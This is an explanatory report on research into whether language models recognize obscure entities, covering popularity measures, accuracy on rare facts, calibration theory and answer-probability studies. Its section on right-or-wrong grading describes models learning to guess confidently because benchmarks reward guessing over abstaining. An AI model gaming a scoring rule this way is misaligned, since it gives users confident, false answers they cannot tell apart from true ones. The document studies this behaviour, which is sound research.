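# Whether language models recognize when a question concerns an obscure entity

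## What it means for a model to recognize an obscure entity

A large language model is trained to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. It picks up facts about people, places, works and organizations along the way, so it can answer many questions about them without looking anything up. Its answers are mostly right for well-known entities such as Paris or Pelé but often wrong for obscure ones, such as a hamlet or a reserve goalkeeper of the 1950s, and the wrong answers tend to read just as smoothly. A model that could tell the two kinds of question apart could warn its user, look the fact up or decline to answer.

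In this field, an entity is anything with a proper name, such as a person, city, film or company. In this report, a model recognizes that an entity is obscure if something measurable in its output or internal activity differs reliably between entities that appear often in the training text and entities that appear rarely or never. This definition assumes nothing about what, if anything, the model experiences.

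### How facts get into a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Training on the sentence "Pelé was born in Três Corações" makes "Três" more likely after "Pelé was born in", but it does not store the birthplace as a separate fact. After training on enough such sentences in enough different wordings, the model also makes this association in wordings that were not in its training text, and it can then reasonably be said to know the fact.

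Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed this process by training small models on short, templated biographies of invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes such as birthplace, university and employer. Early in training, the models learned only general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common. Performance then plateaued at the best level achievable from those statistics alone. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. The models began to tie particular names to particular attributes only after the plateau.

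According to the account that Zucchet and colleagues draw from earlier research, a model's early layers combine the pieces of a name into one representation, further layers add the attributes associated with it, and a late step selects the attribute needed for the answer. If the model has not learned the name, it can still use general statistics to produce a plausible birthplace. In their experiment, overconfident answers about people absent from the training data appeared at the same time as knowledge of individuals. The models were small and had no option of saying "I don't know", so the result does not show what a finished assistant will do, but it does suggest that confident errors need no special cause.

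### Head, tail and the measurement of popularity

Writers mention a few entities very often and most hardly ever. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes web text as following a steep power law, with most knowledge appearing infrequently. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) labels the entity mentions in all of English Wikipedia. About 13,000 entities have more than 1,000 hyperlinks pointing to them, while some 3.2 million have ten or fewer. The very popular entities, which researchers call the head, make up about 0.3% of those with any links, and the many obscure ones form the tail. These counts exclude anything that nobody thought worth a Wikipedia article.

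Entity popularity means how widely people write about an entity. Few developers publish their training text, so researchers usually have to estimate it.

The most familiar estimate is the number of views of the entity's Wikipedia page. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used it in *When Not to Trust Language Models* for PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions designed to cover even very obscure entities. They chose page views because they are easy to look up, whereas counting mentions across billions of tokens takes massive computation, and the training text of models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 is not public.

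Page views are an imperfect proxy for how often a model's training text mentions an entity. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) compares the two directly, which is possible because the developers of the OLMo models publish all 7.4 trillion tokens of their training text. For each of five entity types, the study took the 200 most mentioned and the 200 least mentioned entities in a random sample. Page views and mentions had a rank correlation of 0.755 (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation), but only 0.10 among the least mentioned entities. The overall figure probably overstates how well page views track mentions, since the sample contains only the two extremes. Page views can therefore separate famous entities from obscure ones, but they are close to useless for ranking the obscure ones, and a study that uses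 them to divide obscure entities into narrow bands is measuring mostly noise. Public interest in an entity can also surge after a model's training text was collected, which is why the study stopped its count of page views at the end of 2024.

Other comparisons report widely varying correlations. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options (2026)* compares page views with the probability that 22 models assign to the entity's name, a rough gauge of how familiar the name is to the model. It reports an average correlation of 0.70, with individual models between 0.51 and 0.85. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, found a correlation of only about 0.35 between page views and name counts across 35,868 entities. However, they counted names in a sample of 200,000 Wikipedia articles, in which even the broadcaster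 ESPN appeared only once.

Another proxy is the number of Wikipedia language editions that have an article on the entity. This number doesn't jump when the entity is in the news, but it is coarse. Many tail entities have an article in only one or two languages and so tie with each other, and bots have filled some editions with articles on little-known places and species. A footballer can also get heavy newspaper coverage in one country but have articles in few languages. None of the comparisons above tested this proxy. Some benchmarks use other measures: *Beyond Questions (2026)* counts an entity's statements in Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, and *KGHaluBench (2026)* combines page views, links, neighbors in a knowledge graph and page length into one score.

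When the training text is available, counting how often it mentions an entity comes closest to measuring the cause of a model's knowledge. But it is hard to tell which entity a name refers to. A search for "Buffalo" returns the city, the football team and the animal, and misses a passage that says only "the team". When Gottesman and colleagues retrieved many passages per entity, more than 97% of the passages found with their own entity labels mentioned the right entity, compared with 84% for an exact search for the full name and 27% for a looser search that also accepted aliases.

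An entity can be popular while a given fact about it is rare, so it also matters what one counts. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted training documents that name both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer. The method is rough, since of 300 such documents they read, 33% contained the answer and another 27% contained something relevant. Yet where the two entities appeared together fewer than five times, the count for either one alone was no longer related to accuracy. Gottesman and colleagues likewise found that joint mentions of subject and answer predicted accuracy better than page views did.

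Finally, popularity is a property of an entity, but a question identifies the entity only by a name. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models the same questions using different names for the same subject. Pythia-12B, an open model, answered baseball when asked what sport José García Castro plays, but correctly answered soccer when asked about Pepillo II, another name for the same man. In a preliminary run on an extended PopQA, 23.7% of such pairs had one right answer and one wrong answer. A model may therefore have facts about an entity even when the name in the question is unfamiliar to it.

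### The fall in accuracy

Language models answer less accurately about less popular entities. This finding comes from PopQA and from the document counts of Kandpal and colleagues, and later work in the field starts from it. On the 4,000 least popular questions of PopQA, the models for which Mallen and colleagues give figures got 15% to 19% right. Larger models did better on popular entities but hardly better on obscure ones. Even the low scores include some correct guesses, since a person's name often suggests their nationality, and "red" is a reasonable guess for a question about color.

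Kandpal and colleagues found the same pattern by counting relevant training documents. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% to above 55% as the number of these documents went from ten to 10,000. Human annotators who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions about rare things, which suggests that those questions are not inherently harder. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, with and without the relevant documents for a set of questions. Removing the documents lowered accuracy on questions that originally had many, so the link is probably causal.

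Those models date from 2022, and the reason for the slope has since shifted. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested separately whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can recall it. To test storage, it gave the model the original Wikipedia passage up to the fact, then had the model complete the passage or answer a question about it. To test recall, it asked plain questions without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the 2,150 facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least viewed fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 84.6% from the most viewed pages and 63.3% from the least viewed. Letting the model reason before answering helped more on the rare facts (20 percentage points) than on the popular ones (11). All of these facts come from Wikipedia,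 so failures on more obscure facts may still be due to missing knowledge.

Models do not do worse on every measure when an entity is obscure. *Beyond Questions* found that GPT-5.4 produced a larger share of the known facts about the most popular entities (47% against 34%), but a smaller share of its statements about them were correct (62% against 69%). Popularity is a more dependable predictor of how much a model can say about an entity than of whether a particular statement is true.

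### Three states that look alike from outside

Suppose a model names the wrong city as a footballer's birthplace. At least three different situations could lie behind the error.

A model may be unable to answer a question about a football player for several reasons. The player may be real, but the model learned nothing usable about him in training. The model may know the player but not the fact, since it can train on thousands of passages about Pelé without learning the name of his first schoolteacher. Calderon and colleagues showed that a model can also store a fact and fail to recall it. Finally, the player may not exist, because the user misremembered the name or made it up.

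Even a model that recognized obscure entities perfectly would give no warning of its errors on familiar ones, which are common enough to matter. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know? (2025)* sorts the answers of LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model, by the page views of the subject. The model answered 5% of questions correctly in the least popular group and 52% in the most popular group. In the most popular group, 14% of all answers were wrong even though the model's internal representation of the subject was about as strong as it is for correct answers.

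The states also call for different replies. If the player is unknown to the model, it can say "I don't know of this player." If the player is familiar, the honest reply is that the model knows the player but not this fact. If the player doesn't exist, the ideal reply is that there is no such person, but the model can't justify this from memory alone, because it has no memory of either a real name that was missing from its training text or a name that refers to no one. Researchers use this similarity when they test models with invented names, since they can be nearly certain that there is nothing to know about them.

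Researchers who study real entities have to decide which ones count as known to the model. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for activity inside the model that separates known entities from unknown ones. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. They concede that a lucky guess can put an entity in the wrong group, and that a model may know an entity but miss the particular attributes they asked for. Most "known" and "unknown" labels in this literature have some weakness of this kind.

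### Four outward signs

How a model reacts to a question about an obscure entity depends a good deal on its post-training. A base model is trained only to predict text, so it responds to a question about an obscure player with an answer, because that is the likely continuation. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant through training on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning), training on judgments of which replies are better (preference training), and reinforcement learning, in which the model gets rewards for good results. Some developers use these stages to teach the model to admit ignorance. Ferrando and colleagues note that Google included examples that encourage this when training Gemma 2.

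A model's output could show recognition in four ways. The table applies each to the question "In what city was he born?", asked about Pelé and about José García Castro. The replies and numbers are made up to show a model that recognizes the difference.

| Sign | What researchers record | Pelé | José García Castro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | The probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer | 0.85 for "Três Corações" | 0.08 for "Madrid" |
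| Stated confidence | How sure the model says it is, as a number or a level | "98%" | "20%" |
| Hedging | Wording that weakens a claim without withdrawing it | "He was born in Três Corações." | "He was probably born in Madrid." |
| Abstention | Declining to answer for lack of knowledge | Answers | "I don't know where he was born." |

Answer probability is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each token in the answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.85. The other signs appear in the model's written output and may not match this probability. For example, a model may answer "Madrid" without hedging even though it assigns that answer a probability of only 0.08. Abstention here excludes refusals on safety grounds, which are unrelated to the model's knowledge.

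### Why calibration is not enough

Researchers most often judge a model's confidence by its calibration, meaning how closely it matches the model's accuracy. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Calibration is a reasonable requirement, but a model can meet it without recognizing that any entity is obscure.

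Suppose a model answers 100 questions about head entities, such as Pelé, and 100 about tail entities, such as a reserve goalkeeper, and gets 95 of the former and 25 of the latter right. It is right on 120 of 200 questions, or 60%. If it reports 60% confidence on every question, it is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, because its confidence matches its accuracy. But it is underconfident by 35 points on the head entities and overconfident by 35 points on the tail entities, and the confidence it reports doesn't help a user tell which answers are more likely to be right.

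This model lacks discrimination, the ability of a signal to rank one class of case above another. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen head entity gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen tail entity, with ties counted as half. The model that always reports 60% scores 0.5, which is chance. A model that reports 95% on the head and 25% on the tail scores 1.0, which is perfect separation, and is also calibrated. One that reports 99% and 90% also scores 1.0, although its confidence in the tail is 65 points too high. Someone who knew how far off that model's confidence was could correct it, but no correction can make a constant 60% separate head from tail. Abstention needs the same check, because a model that declines half of all questions, whether the entity is famous or obscure, has not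 singled out the obscure ones.

AUROC also depends on the two classes being compared. The model that reports 95% on head questions and 25% on tail questions separates head from tail perfectly. The same reports score only about 0.86 at ranking its correct answers above its wrong ones, because the model gives the five head questions it gets wrong the same 95% as the other head questions, and the 25 tail questions it gets right the same 25% as the other tail questions.

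## Theory: what a model should do with facts it has rarely seen

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) distinguish systematic facts, such as 572 < 120523, which follow from a rule, from arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which can't be worked out from other people's birthdays. They proved that a well-calibrated base model must hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods, about arbitrary facts, at a rate one can estimate by counting the facts that appear only once in its training text. The proof assumes error-free training text, so bad data can't be the whole explanation for hallucinations.

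### The seen-once bound

The argument uses the Good-Turing estimate, a statistical method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a model trains on 100 million documents, each giving one person's birthday. Twenty million documents concern people who appear in no other document, and the other 80 million concern a million famous people. The share seen once is 20 million out of 100 million, or 20%. (The denominator is the number of documents. Counted by person, 95% appear only once, but the bound doesn't use that figure.)

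If we remove one document from the pile at random, there is a 20% chance that its subject appears nowhere in the rest. The chance is almost the same for a new document from the same source, so about 20% of new documents should concern people missing from the training text.

Now suppose users ask about birthdays in the same proportions. For about 20% of the questions, the model can only guess among 365 dates. If it always answers, it gets 364 out of 365 of these wrong, or 19.9% of all questions, even if it remembers every birthday in its training text.

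The model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but then it would not be calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, which concerns the statements a model generates. Calibration requires that the statements to which the model assigns a probability of, say, one in a billion each make up, on average, one in a billion of the statements in real text. In the example, 20% of the statements in real text concern people missing from the training text, so a model that never made such statements would be miscalibrated by 20 percentage points. A calibrated model has to make them about as often as they appear in real text, and because it can't tell the true ones from the false ones, nearly all of those it makes are false.

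In its simplest form, the result holds for at least 99% of training sets:

error rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. The proof assumes that the documents are independent samples from a fixed source, that each contains at most one arbitrary fact, and that falsehoods far outnumber facts. It also assumes that the training text gives no hint about which missing statements are true. This last assumption matters most. If many people ate the same lunch every day, for example, a model could learn the habit and make fewer errors about lunches.

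This formula works poorly for birthdays, though they are a popular illustration. Each right date has 364 wrong ones, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the minimum error rate falls below zero. The formula gives a more useful minimum for facts with far more false alternatives, such as who ate what, where, when and why. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved a version that works for birthdays and also allows for questions and for training text that sometimes reads "I don't know". Apart from miscalibration, it subtracts only 2/364 and (35 + 6 ln n)/√n, which leaves a minimum error rate of about 18% in the example. They also showed that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20%, so under these assumptions the share of facts seen once is close to the lowest achievable error rate.

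The best model in the example gets every seen-once fact right and errs only on people it has no information about. Real models usually need many passages to learn a fact, as Kandpal and colleagues showed by counting documents, so they do worse and the bound is a minimum. The bound also applies to questions asked in the same proportions as the training text, so a test made up mostly of obscure subjects should produce a much higher error rate.

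More training text may not help much. Kalai and Vempala point out that in power-law data, the share of entities that appear exactly once often stays constant as the data grow.

If every fact of some type appears several times, as the capitals of countries do, the share of facts seen once is zero and the bound doesn't rule out a model that makes no errors. Kalai and Vempala expected book and article references to be mostly of this type, because authors list their work in many places. Yet models have been notorious for inventing references. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) reply that these errors don't contradict a lower bound, and that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database. That is a fair reply, but it means that the share of facts seen once explains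 only some of the errors.

### From generating answers to classifying them

To cover errors of other kinds, Kalai and colleagues compare generating a valid reply with a task that seems easier, which is judging whether a given reply is valid. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid replies, sampled from the training distribution, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test. If there are E possible errors, it counts a reply as valid when it assigns that reply a probability above 1/E. The theorem, in its simplest form, is:

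error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid replies ÷ E) − δ

The last term, δ, is a weak measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output above the 1/E threshold and the share of real text above it.

The proof covers two ways a model can fail the test. The first is to assign an error a probability above the threshold. Each error makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model generates such an error with a probability above 1/E, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's rate of generating errors as to its failure rate on the test. The second is to assign a valid reply a probability at or below the threshold. If such replies make up much of real text, a calibrated model must put about as much of its own output at or below the threshold. There are few valid replies, and each of those in this range has a probability of at most 1/E, so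 little of that output can be valid and the rest must be errors.

If one person's birthday is missing from the training text, a model might assign each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date. It correctly rejects the wrong dates but also rejects the true date, which makes up half of the test, so its misclassification rate is 50%. The theorem gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

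If the model instead always replies "I don't know", although the training text always gives a date, then every reply it gives is one that never appears in real text. This makes δ equal to 1, so the theorem no longer requires any errors. A model that lacks the fact can therefore avoid errors only by giving up calibration.

Base models don't usually do this. They are trained to match the distribution of real text, and Kalai and colleagues show that if δ is not zero, scaling the above-threshold probabilities up or down would bring the model closer to that distribution. Training should therefore push δ toward zero in any model flexible enough to make the adjustment. Post-training has other objectives, and OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning but less so afterward. The theorem therefore explains why base models make things up, but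 not why finished assistants do.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues attribute guessing by assistants to how developers test them. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". However uncertain the model is, at least one answer has some chance of being correct, so abstaining is never the best choice. A model with a 20% chance of being right would average 0.2 points by answering and zero by abstaining.

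In 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth, WildBench, seemed likely to score "I don't know" below a fair answer with factual errors. Developers who choose models by these scores will tend to choose ones that guess. In one factual test, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini answered more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini but also gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. They conclude that a few special tests for hallucination can't offset the pressure to guess from all the other benchmarks.

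The arithmetic is indisputable, but the causal claim is less certain. A survey of benchmarks shows how they score abstention but can't establish how much that scoring influenced any particular model, and some developers do train their models to answer "I don't know."

### A threshold for answering

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If a model has probability p of being right, answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t). This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so the best policy is to answer in that case and abstain otherwise.

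At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 version lists the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.) If a model has a 20% chance of being right, its expected score from answering is 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2, so it should abstain, which scores 0 at every threshold. The table gives the expected score from answering at several thresholds.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Answering with a 20% chance of being right | Answering with an 80% chance of being right |
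|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong grading) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7.0 | −1.0 |

The 2026 version states the same rule as a reward, with 1 point for a correct answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. At t = 0.75, answering earns an expected 0.2 points and abstaining earns a certain 0.75, so the model should still abstain.

A model can score higher under this rule by recognizing obscure entities, even though the rule does not refer to obscurity. The model described earlier gets 95 of 100 questions about head entities right and 25 of 100 about tail entities. At t = 0.75, answering all 200 questions scores 120 − 80 × 3 = −120. If the model gives itself a 60% chance on every question, it is calibrated, but it abstains on everything and scores 0. If it tells the two groups apart and gives itself 95% on the head and 25% on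 the tail, it is still calibrated, but it answers only the head questions and scores 95 − 5 × 3 = 80.

Kalai and colleagues argue for stating the threshold in the question, instead of just penalizing errors when scoring, because the right penalty depends on the use. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up elevator capacity limit. If the question doesn't state the penalty, only a model that is always right can be best for every use. They concede that users rarely state a threshold, so tests that state one are less like ordinary use.

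### Objections and replies

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Several writers have claimed that they are inevitable in general, and the title of Kalai and Vempala's paper can be read that way. A program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator is a counterexample to the general claim, because it could answer what it covers, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never err. But it would be of little use for anything outside its database. Kalai and colleagues also cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. A model that abstains avoids errors by giving a narrower range of answers.

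OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that improving accuracy won't eliminate hallucinations. Accuracy will never reach 100%, it says, because some questions have no available answer. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid hallucinating by being badly calibrated. They define innovation as the probability that a model assigns to statements outside its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions that facts are sparse and that the training data contain no information about the missing ones, a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, even if it is badly calibrated. A model that hallucinates must also innovate, because the training data contain only facts.

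Without an extra assumption about how probable the missing statements are, Kalai and Vempala's minimum error rate shrinks as the training set grows and eventually falls below zero, so enough text might still eliminate the errors. Das and Srivastava obtain a minimum that doesn't shrink in this way, and they don't need the assumption. However, their framework counts any statement that the source would never produce as a hallucination, even a true one, so it fits birthdays better than conclusions that a model could correctly draw from other facts.

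### What the theory leaves open

All of these results concern facts rather than entities, and a fact can be rare even if its subject is famous. An example is the name of Pelé's first schoolteacher.

The theory also doesn't settle whether a real model has a usable estimate of its own chance of being right, which the threshold rule assumes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, breaks this assumption into parts: abstaining must be an available reply, the model must apply the threshold to a probability of being correct, and it must have a usable estimate of that probability and use it. A model can therefore abstain often without following the threshold. In Moon's tests of small open models, offering abstention as a reply changed behavior far more than raising the threshold did.

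A model can be calibrated without having a usable estimate, like the model that reports 60% on every question. A low δ is an even weaker guarantee, since a model that spread its probability evenly over all dates for everyone, including Einstein, would have a δ of zero. Errors also don't show that a model lacks a usable estimate. Kalai and Vempala cite research in which hallucinations could be detected from a model's probabilities or internal activity. They see no conflict with their theorem, since even an ideal model would hallucinate if its goal were to predict text.

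Kalai and colleagues give an example in which a model may have failed to use such an estimate. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. The different answers suggest that the model assigned no single date a high probability, which would have been a good reason to abstain.

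## Answer probabilities measured against popularity

A program that could read DeepSeek-V3's probabilities might have recognized its first answer about Adam Kalai's birthday as a guess. Several research groups have tested whether this works in general by comparing the probability a model assigns to its answer with the popularity of the entity in the question. The probabilities tend to be lower for obscure entities, but they fall much less than accuracy does, and they depend heavily on which answer the model happens to produce.

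### Turning token probabilities into one number

Multiplying token probabilities gives long answers lower scores. Ten tokens at 0.95 each, for example, have a product of only 0.60. Many studies therefore average the token probabilities, but the result depends heavily on which average they use. Suppose a model guesses a player's birthplace, and the city's name takes three tokens. The model assigns 0.08 to the first token, because many cities are possible, and then 0.97 and 0.99 to the other two, because few other names begin that way. The product is 0.08, the geometric mean (here the cube root of the product) is 0.43, and the arithmetic mean is 0.68. The arithmetic mean gives each token that completes the name as much weight as the token that selects the city, so a wild guess can look fairly confident.

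None of these numbers is the probability that the answer is true. "New York" and "New York City" name the same birthplace but split the probability, so a model that knows the fact may still assign each wording a modest probability. A model can also assign a high probability based on little more than the fact that certain words often appear together. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024), LLaMA and Gemma models further trained on narrative text about invented facts could answer simple questions about those facts but did poorly on tasks that required reasoning with them.

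Answer probability is still good at ranking answers. On PopQA, *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that it ranked right answers above wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.83 for instruction-tuned models and 0.88 for reasoning models. The probabilities were poorly calibrated, however, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.41 for instruction-tuned models and 0.30 for reasoning models. A user could sort these answers by reliability but could not assume that an answer with a probability of 0.9 had a 90% chance of being right.

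### Films, songs and basketball players

In *How Knowledge Popularity Influences and Enhances LLM Knowledge Boundary Perception*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) compared answer probability directly with popularity. They asked Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-7B and ChatGPT (a version of GPT-3.5) who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured confidence as the arithmetic mean of the answer's token probabilities. They measured an entity's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it, and also counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the question entity and the answer entity.

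The films were the most popular of the three kinds of subject, and the basketball players were the least popular. Each cell of the table gives the share of correct answers and then the average confidence.

| Model | Films | Songs | Basketball players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 73% / 91% | 39% / 80% | 13% / 60% |
| Qwen2-7B | 43% / 82% | 26% / 78% | 10% / 75% |
| ChatGPT | 95% / 99% | 73% / 95% | 35% / 79% |

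Every model's confidence falls from left to right, as it should, but by much less than its accuracy. Between films and players, Qwen2's accuracy drops by 33 percentage points and its confidence by 8. Directors and birthplaces are different kinds of fact, so popularity may not explain the whole difference between columns.

The comparison is cleaner within each subject, where the rank correlation between the popularity of the question entity and the model's confidence was positive for all three models. Across the three subjects, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.41, which counts as weak recognition by the definition used here. In seven of the nine model-subject pairs, popularity correlated more closely with confidence than with accuracy. Ni and colleagues suggest that a familiar question may raise a model's confidence even when the model can't answer correctly.

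Ni and colleagues also concluded that models perceive the limits of their knowledge better on popular subjects. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because an overconfident model can improve its score simply by being right more often. Each answer's score is 1 minus the gap between its confidence and its correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If a model reports 90% confidence on everything and correctly answers 95 of 100 questions about popular subjects and 25 of 100 about obscure ones, it scores 0.86 on the popular subjects and 0.30 on the obscure ones, although its confidence doesn't distinguish between them. The paper's graphs show the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowing as subjects become more popular, but this happens because accuracy rises toward confidence.

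### The entity asked about and the answer given

Ni and colleagues also compared confidence with the popularity of the model's answer and with how often that answer appears in the same Wikipedia articles as the question entity. For films, this co-occurrence tracked confidence more closely than the film's popularity did. Llama-3-8B's confidence had a correlation of 0.65 with how often the film and the director the model named appear in the same articles, compared with 0.40 for the film's popularity. The figures were 0.68 and 0.41 for Qwen2, and 0.30 and 0.21 for ChatGPT. Co-occurrence also tracked confidence more closely than popularity did for songs. The answer's popularity was a weaker guide than co-occurrence, and only for ChatGPT did it track confidence better than the popularity of the film or song. For basketball players, the confidence of the two smaller models had almost no correlation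 with co-occurrence (0.01 and 0.07) and only a weak one with the player's popularity (0.17 and 0.15). The models got about nine in ten of these questions wrong, so perhaps they had stored few associations that their confidence could reflect.

A film's popularity is hard to separate from its co-occurrence with its director, because a famous film appears in many articles and many of those name the director. Part of the correlation between popularity and the model's confidence may therefore come from co-occurrence. On average, a model is less confident about an obscure film, but this may be due less to the film's obscurity than to the model's weak association between the film and the director the model names.

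Co-occurrence also had the strongest correlation in a study that used counts from actual training text, though the study measured a different outcome. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examined how cleanly the open OLMo models encode relations, such as the one between a country and its currency, as a simple linear operation on their internal activity. The quality of this encoding had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subject and object appear together, 0.66 with subject frequency and 0.59 with object frequency.

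### Popular wrong answers

When the models studied by Ni and colleagues were wrong, they tended to name an entity that was more popular than the correct one but appeared less often with the subject of the question. Ni and colleagues attribute this to overgeneralization, in which a model learns a frequent answer and then uses it in too many similar contexts. This resembles the early reliance on general statistics that Zucchet and colleagues saw in their small models.

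The basketball questions show how such guesses can be mistaken for knowledge. Qwen2's accuracy was almost unrelated to the player's popularity (0.01) but clearly related to the popularity of the true birthplace (0.35), and Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern less strongly (0.12 and 0.29). One would expect this if the models mostly guessed well-known cities and were right when the player happened to come from one. ChatGPT, which answered more questions correctly, did not show the pattern.

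Guessing the more popular answer is often sensible. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training text of OLMo-2-13B and found that larger ones tend to be mentioned more often, with a correlation of 0.62 between mentions and land area on logarithmic scales. A model can therefore do better than chance at picking the larger of two countries using only how often their names appeared in its training text. Such a guess does harm when the model assigns it a high probability.

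Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, looked for wrong answers whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. On PopQA, these errors were most common for subjects with between 10 and 10,000 monthly page views. Base models made only 38 to 104 such errors in about 22,000 questions, depending on the model, while their post-trained versions made many more. Base models' low probabilities on unfamiliar entities suggest that, after pretraining, these probabilities can serve as a usable warning, at least in the tested models, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters.

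### Correcting confidence with popularity data

If a popular but wrong answer rarely appears with the subject of the question, counting how often the two appear together should help identify the error. Ni and colleagues built a correction on this idea. For each answer, a small neural network receives the model's confidence, the popularity of both the question entity and the answer, and the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both. They trained the network on half of the questions, with the model's answers labeled as right or wrong, and then used it to predict whether the model's other answers were right.

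In one case, Llama-3-8B wrongly named Coline Serreau as the director of Claude Lelouch's film *Itinéraire d'un enfant gâté*, with a confidence of 0.95. This was above 0.85, the best cut-off for telling right film answers from wrong ones by confidence alone. But only one article mentioned both the film and Serreau, compared with an average of 15 for film answers, and the network rejected the answer. The network also rejected a correct answer. Llama-3-8B named Rob Epstein as a director of *The Celluloid Closet* with a confidence of 0.99, but the network rejected this because the count of shared articles was zero. That count is probably a mistake, since an article about a film normally names its director.

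Across all models and subjects, a cut-off on answer probability alone correctly classified 78.4% of answers as right or wrong. The popularity of the question entity alone classified 68.7% correctly, and the co-occurrence count, which measures how often the entity and the answer appear together in text, classified 79.9%. All the signals combined reached 83.7%. An entity's obscurity is therefore a weaker guide to whether an answer is right than how often the entity and the answer are mentioned together.

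The correction requires labeled questions of the same kind, a Wikidata entry for each entity, and a Wikipedia search for each pair of names. A system that can run that search could often read the answer directly. When Ni and colleagues replaced the counts with the model's own ratings of its familiarity, on a scale of 1 to 10, the result was 80.3%, a small gain over confidence alone but one that requires no search.

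### A test with popular wrong options

Ni and colleagues observed which wrong answers models chose, while the August 2026 study *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* controlled which wrong answers were available, using 12,210 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o proposed 20 wrong answers to each question, and the researchers selected three based on Wikipedia page views. They varied the popularity of the wrong options while keeping the question and the right answer the same. Confidence here means the probability of the chosen letter after scaling the probabilities of A, B, C and D to add up to 1. It can't fall below 0.25, so it isn't comparable with the averages above.

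Across 22 open models, confidence, measured as the probability of the chosen answer's letter, stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 whether the choice was obscure or popular. Accuracy fell from 0.45 for the least popular choices to 0.03 for the most popular, so confidence did not indicate when a model had picked a famous wrong answer.

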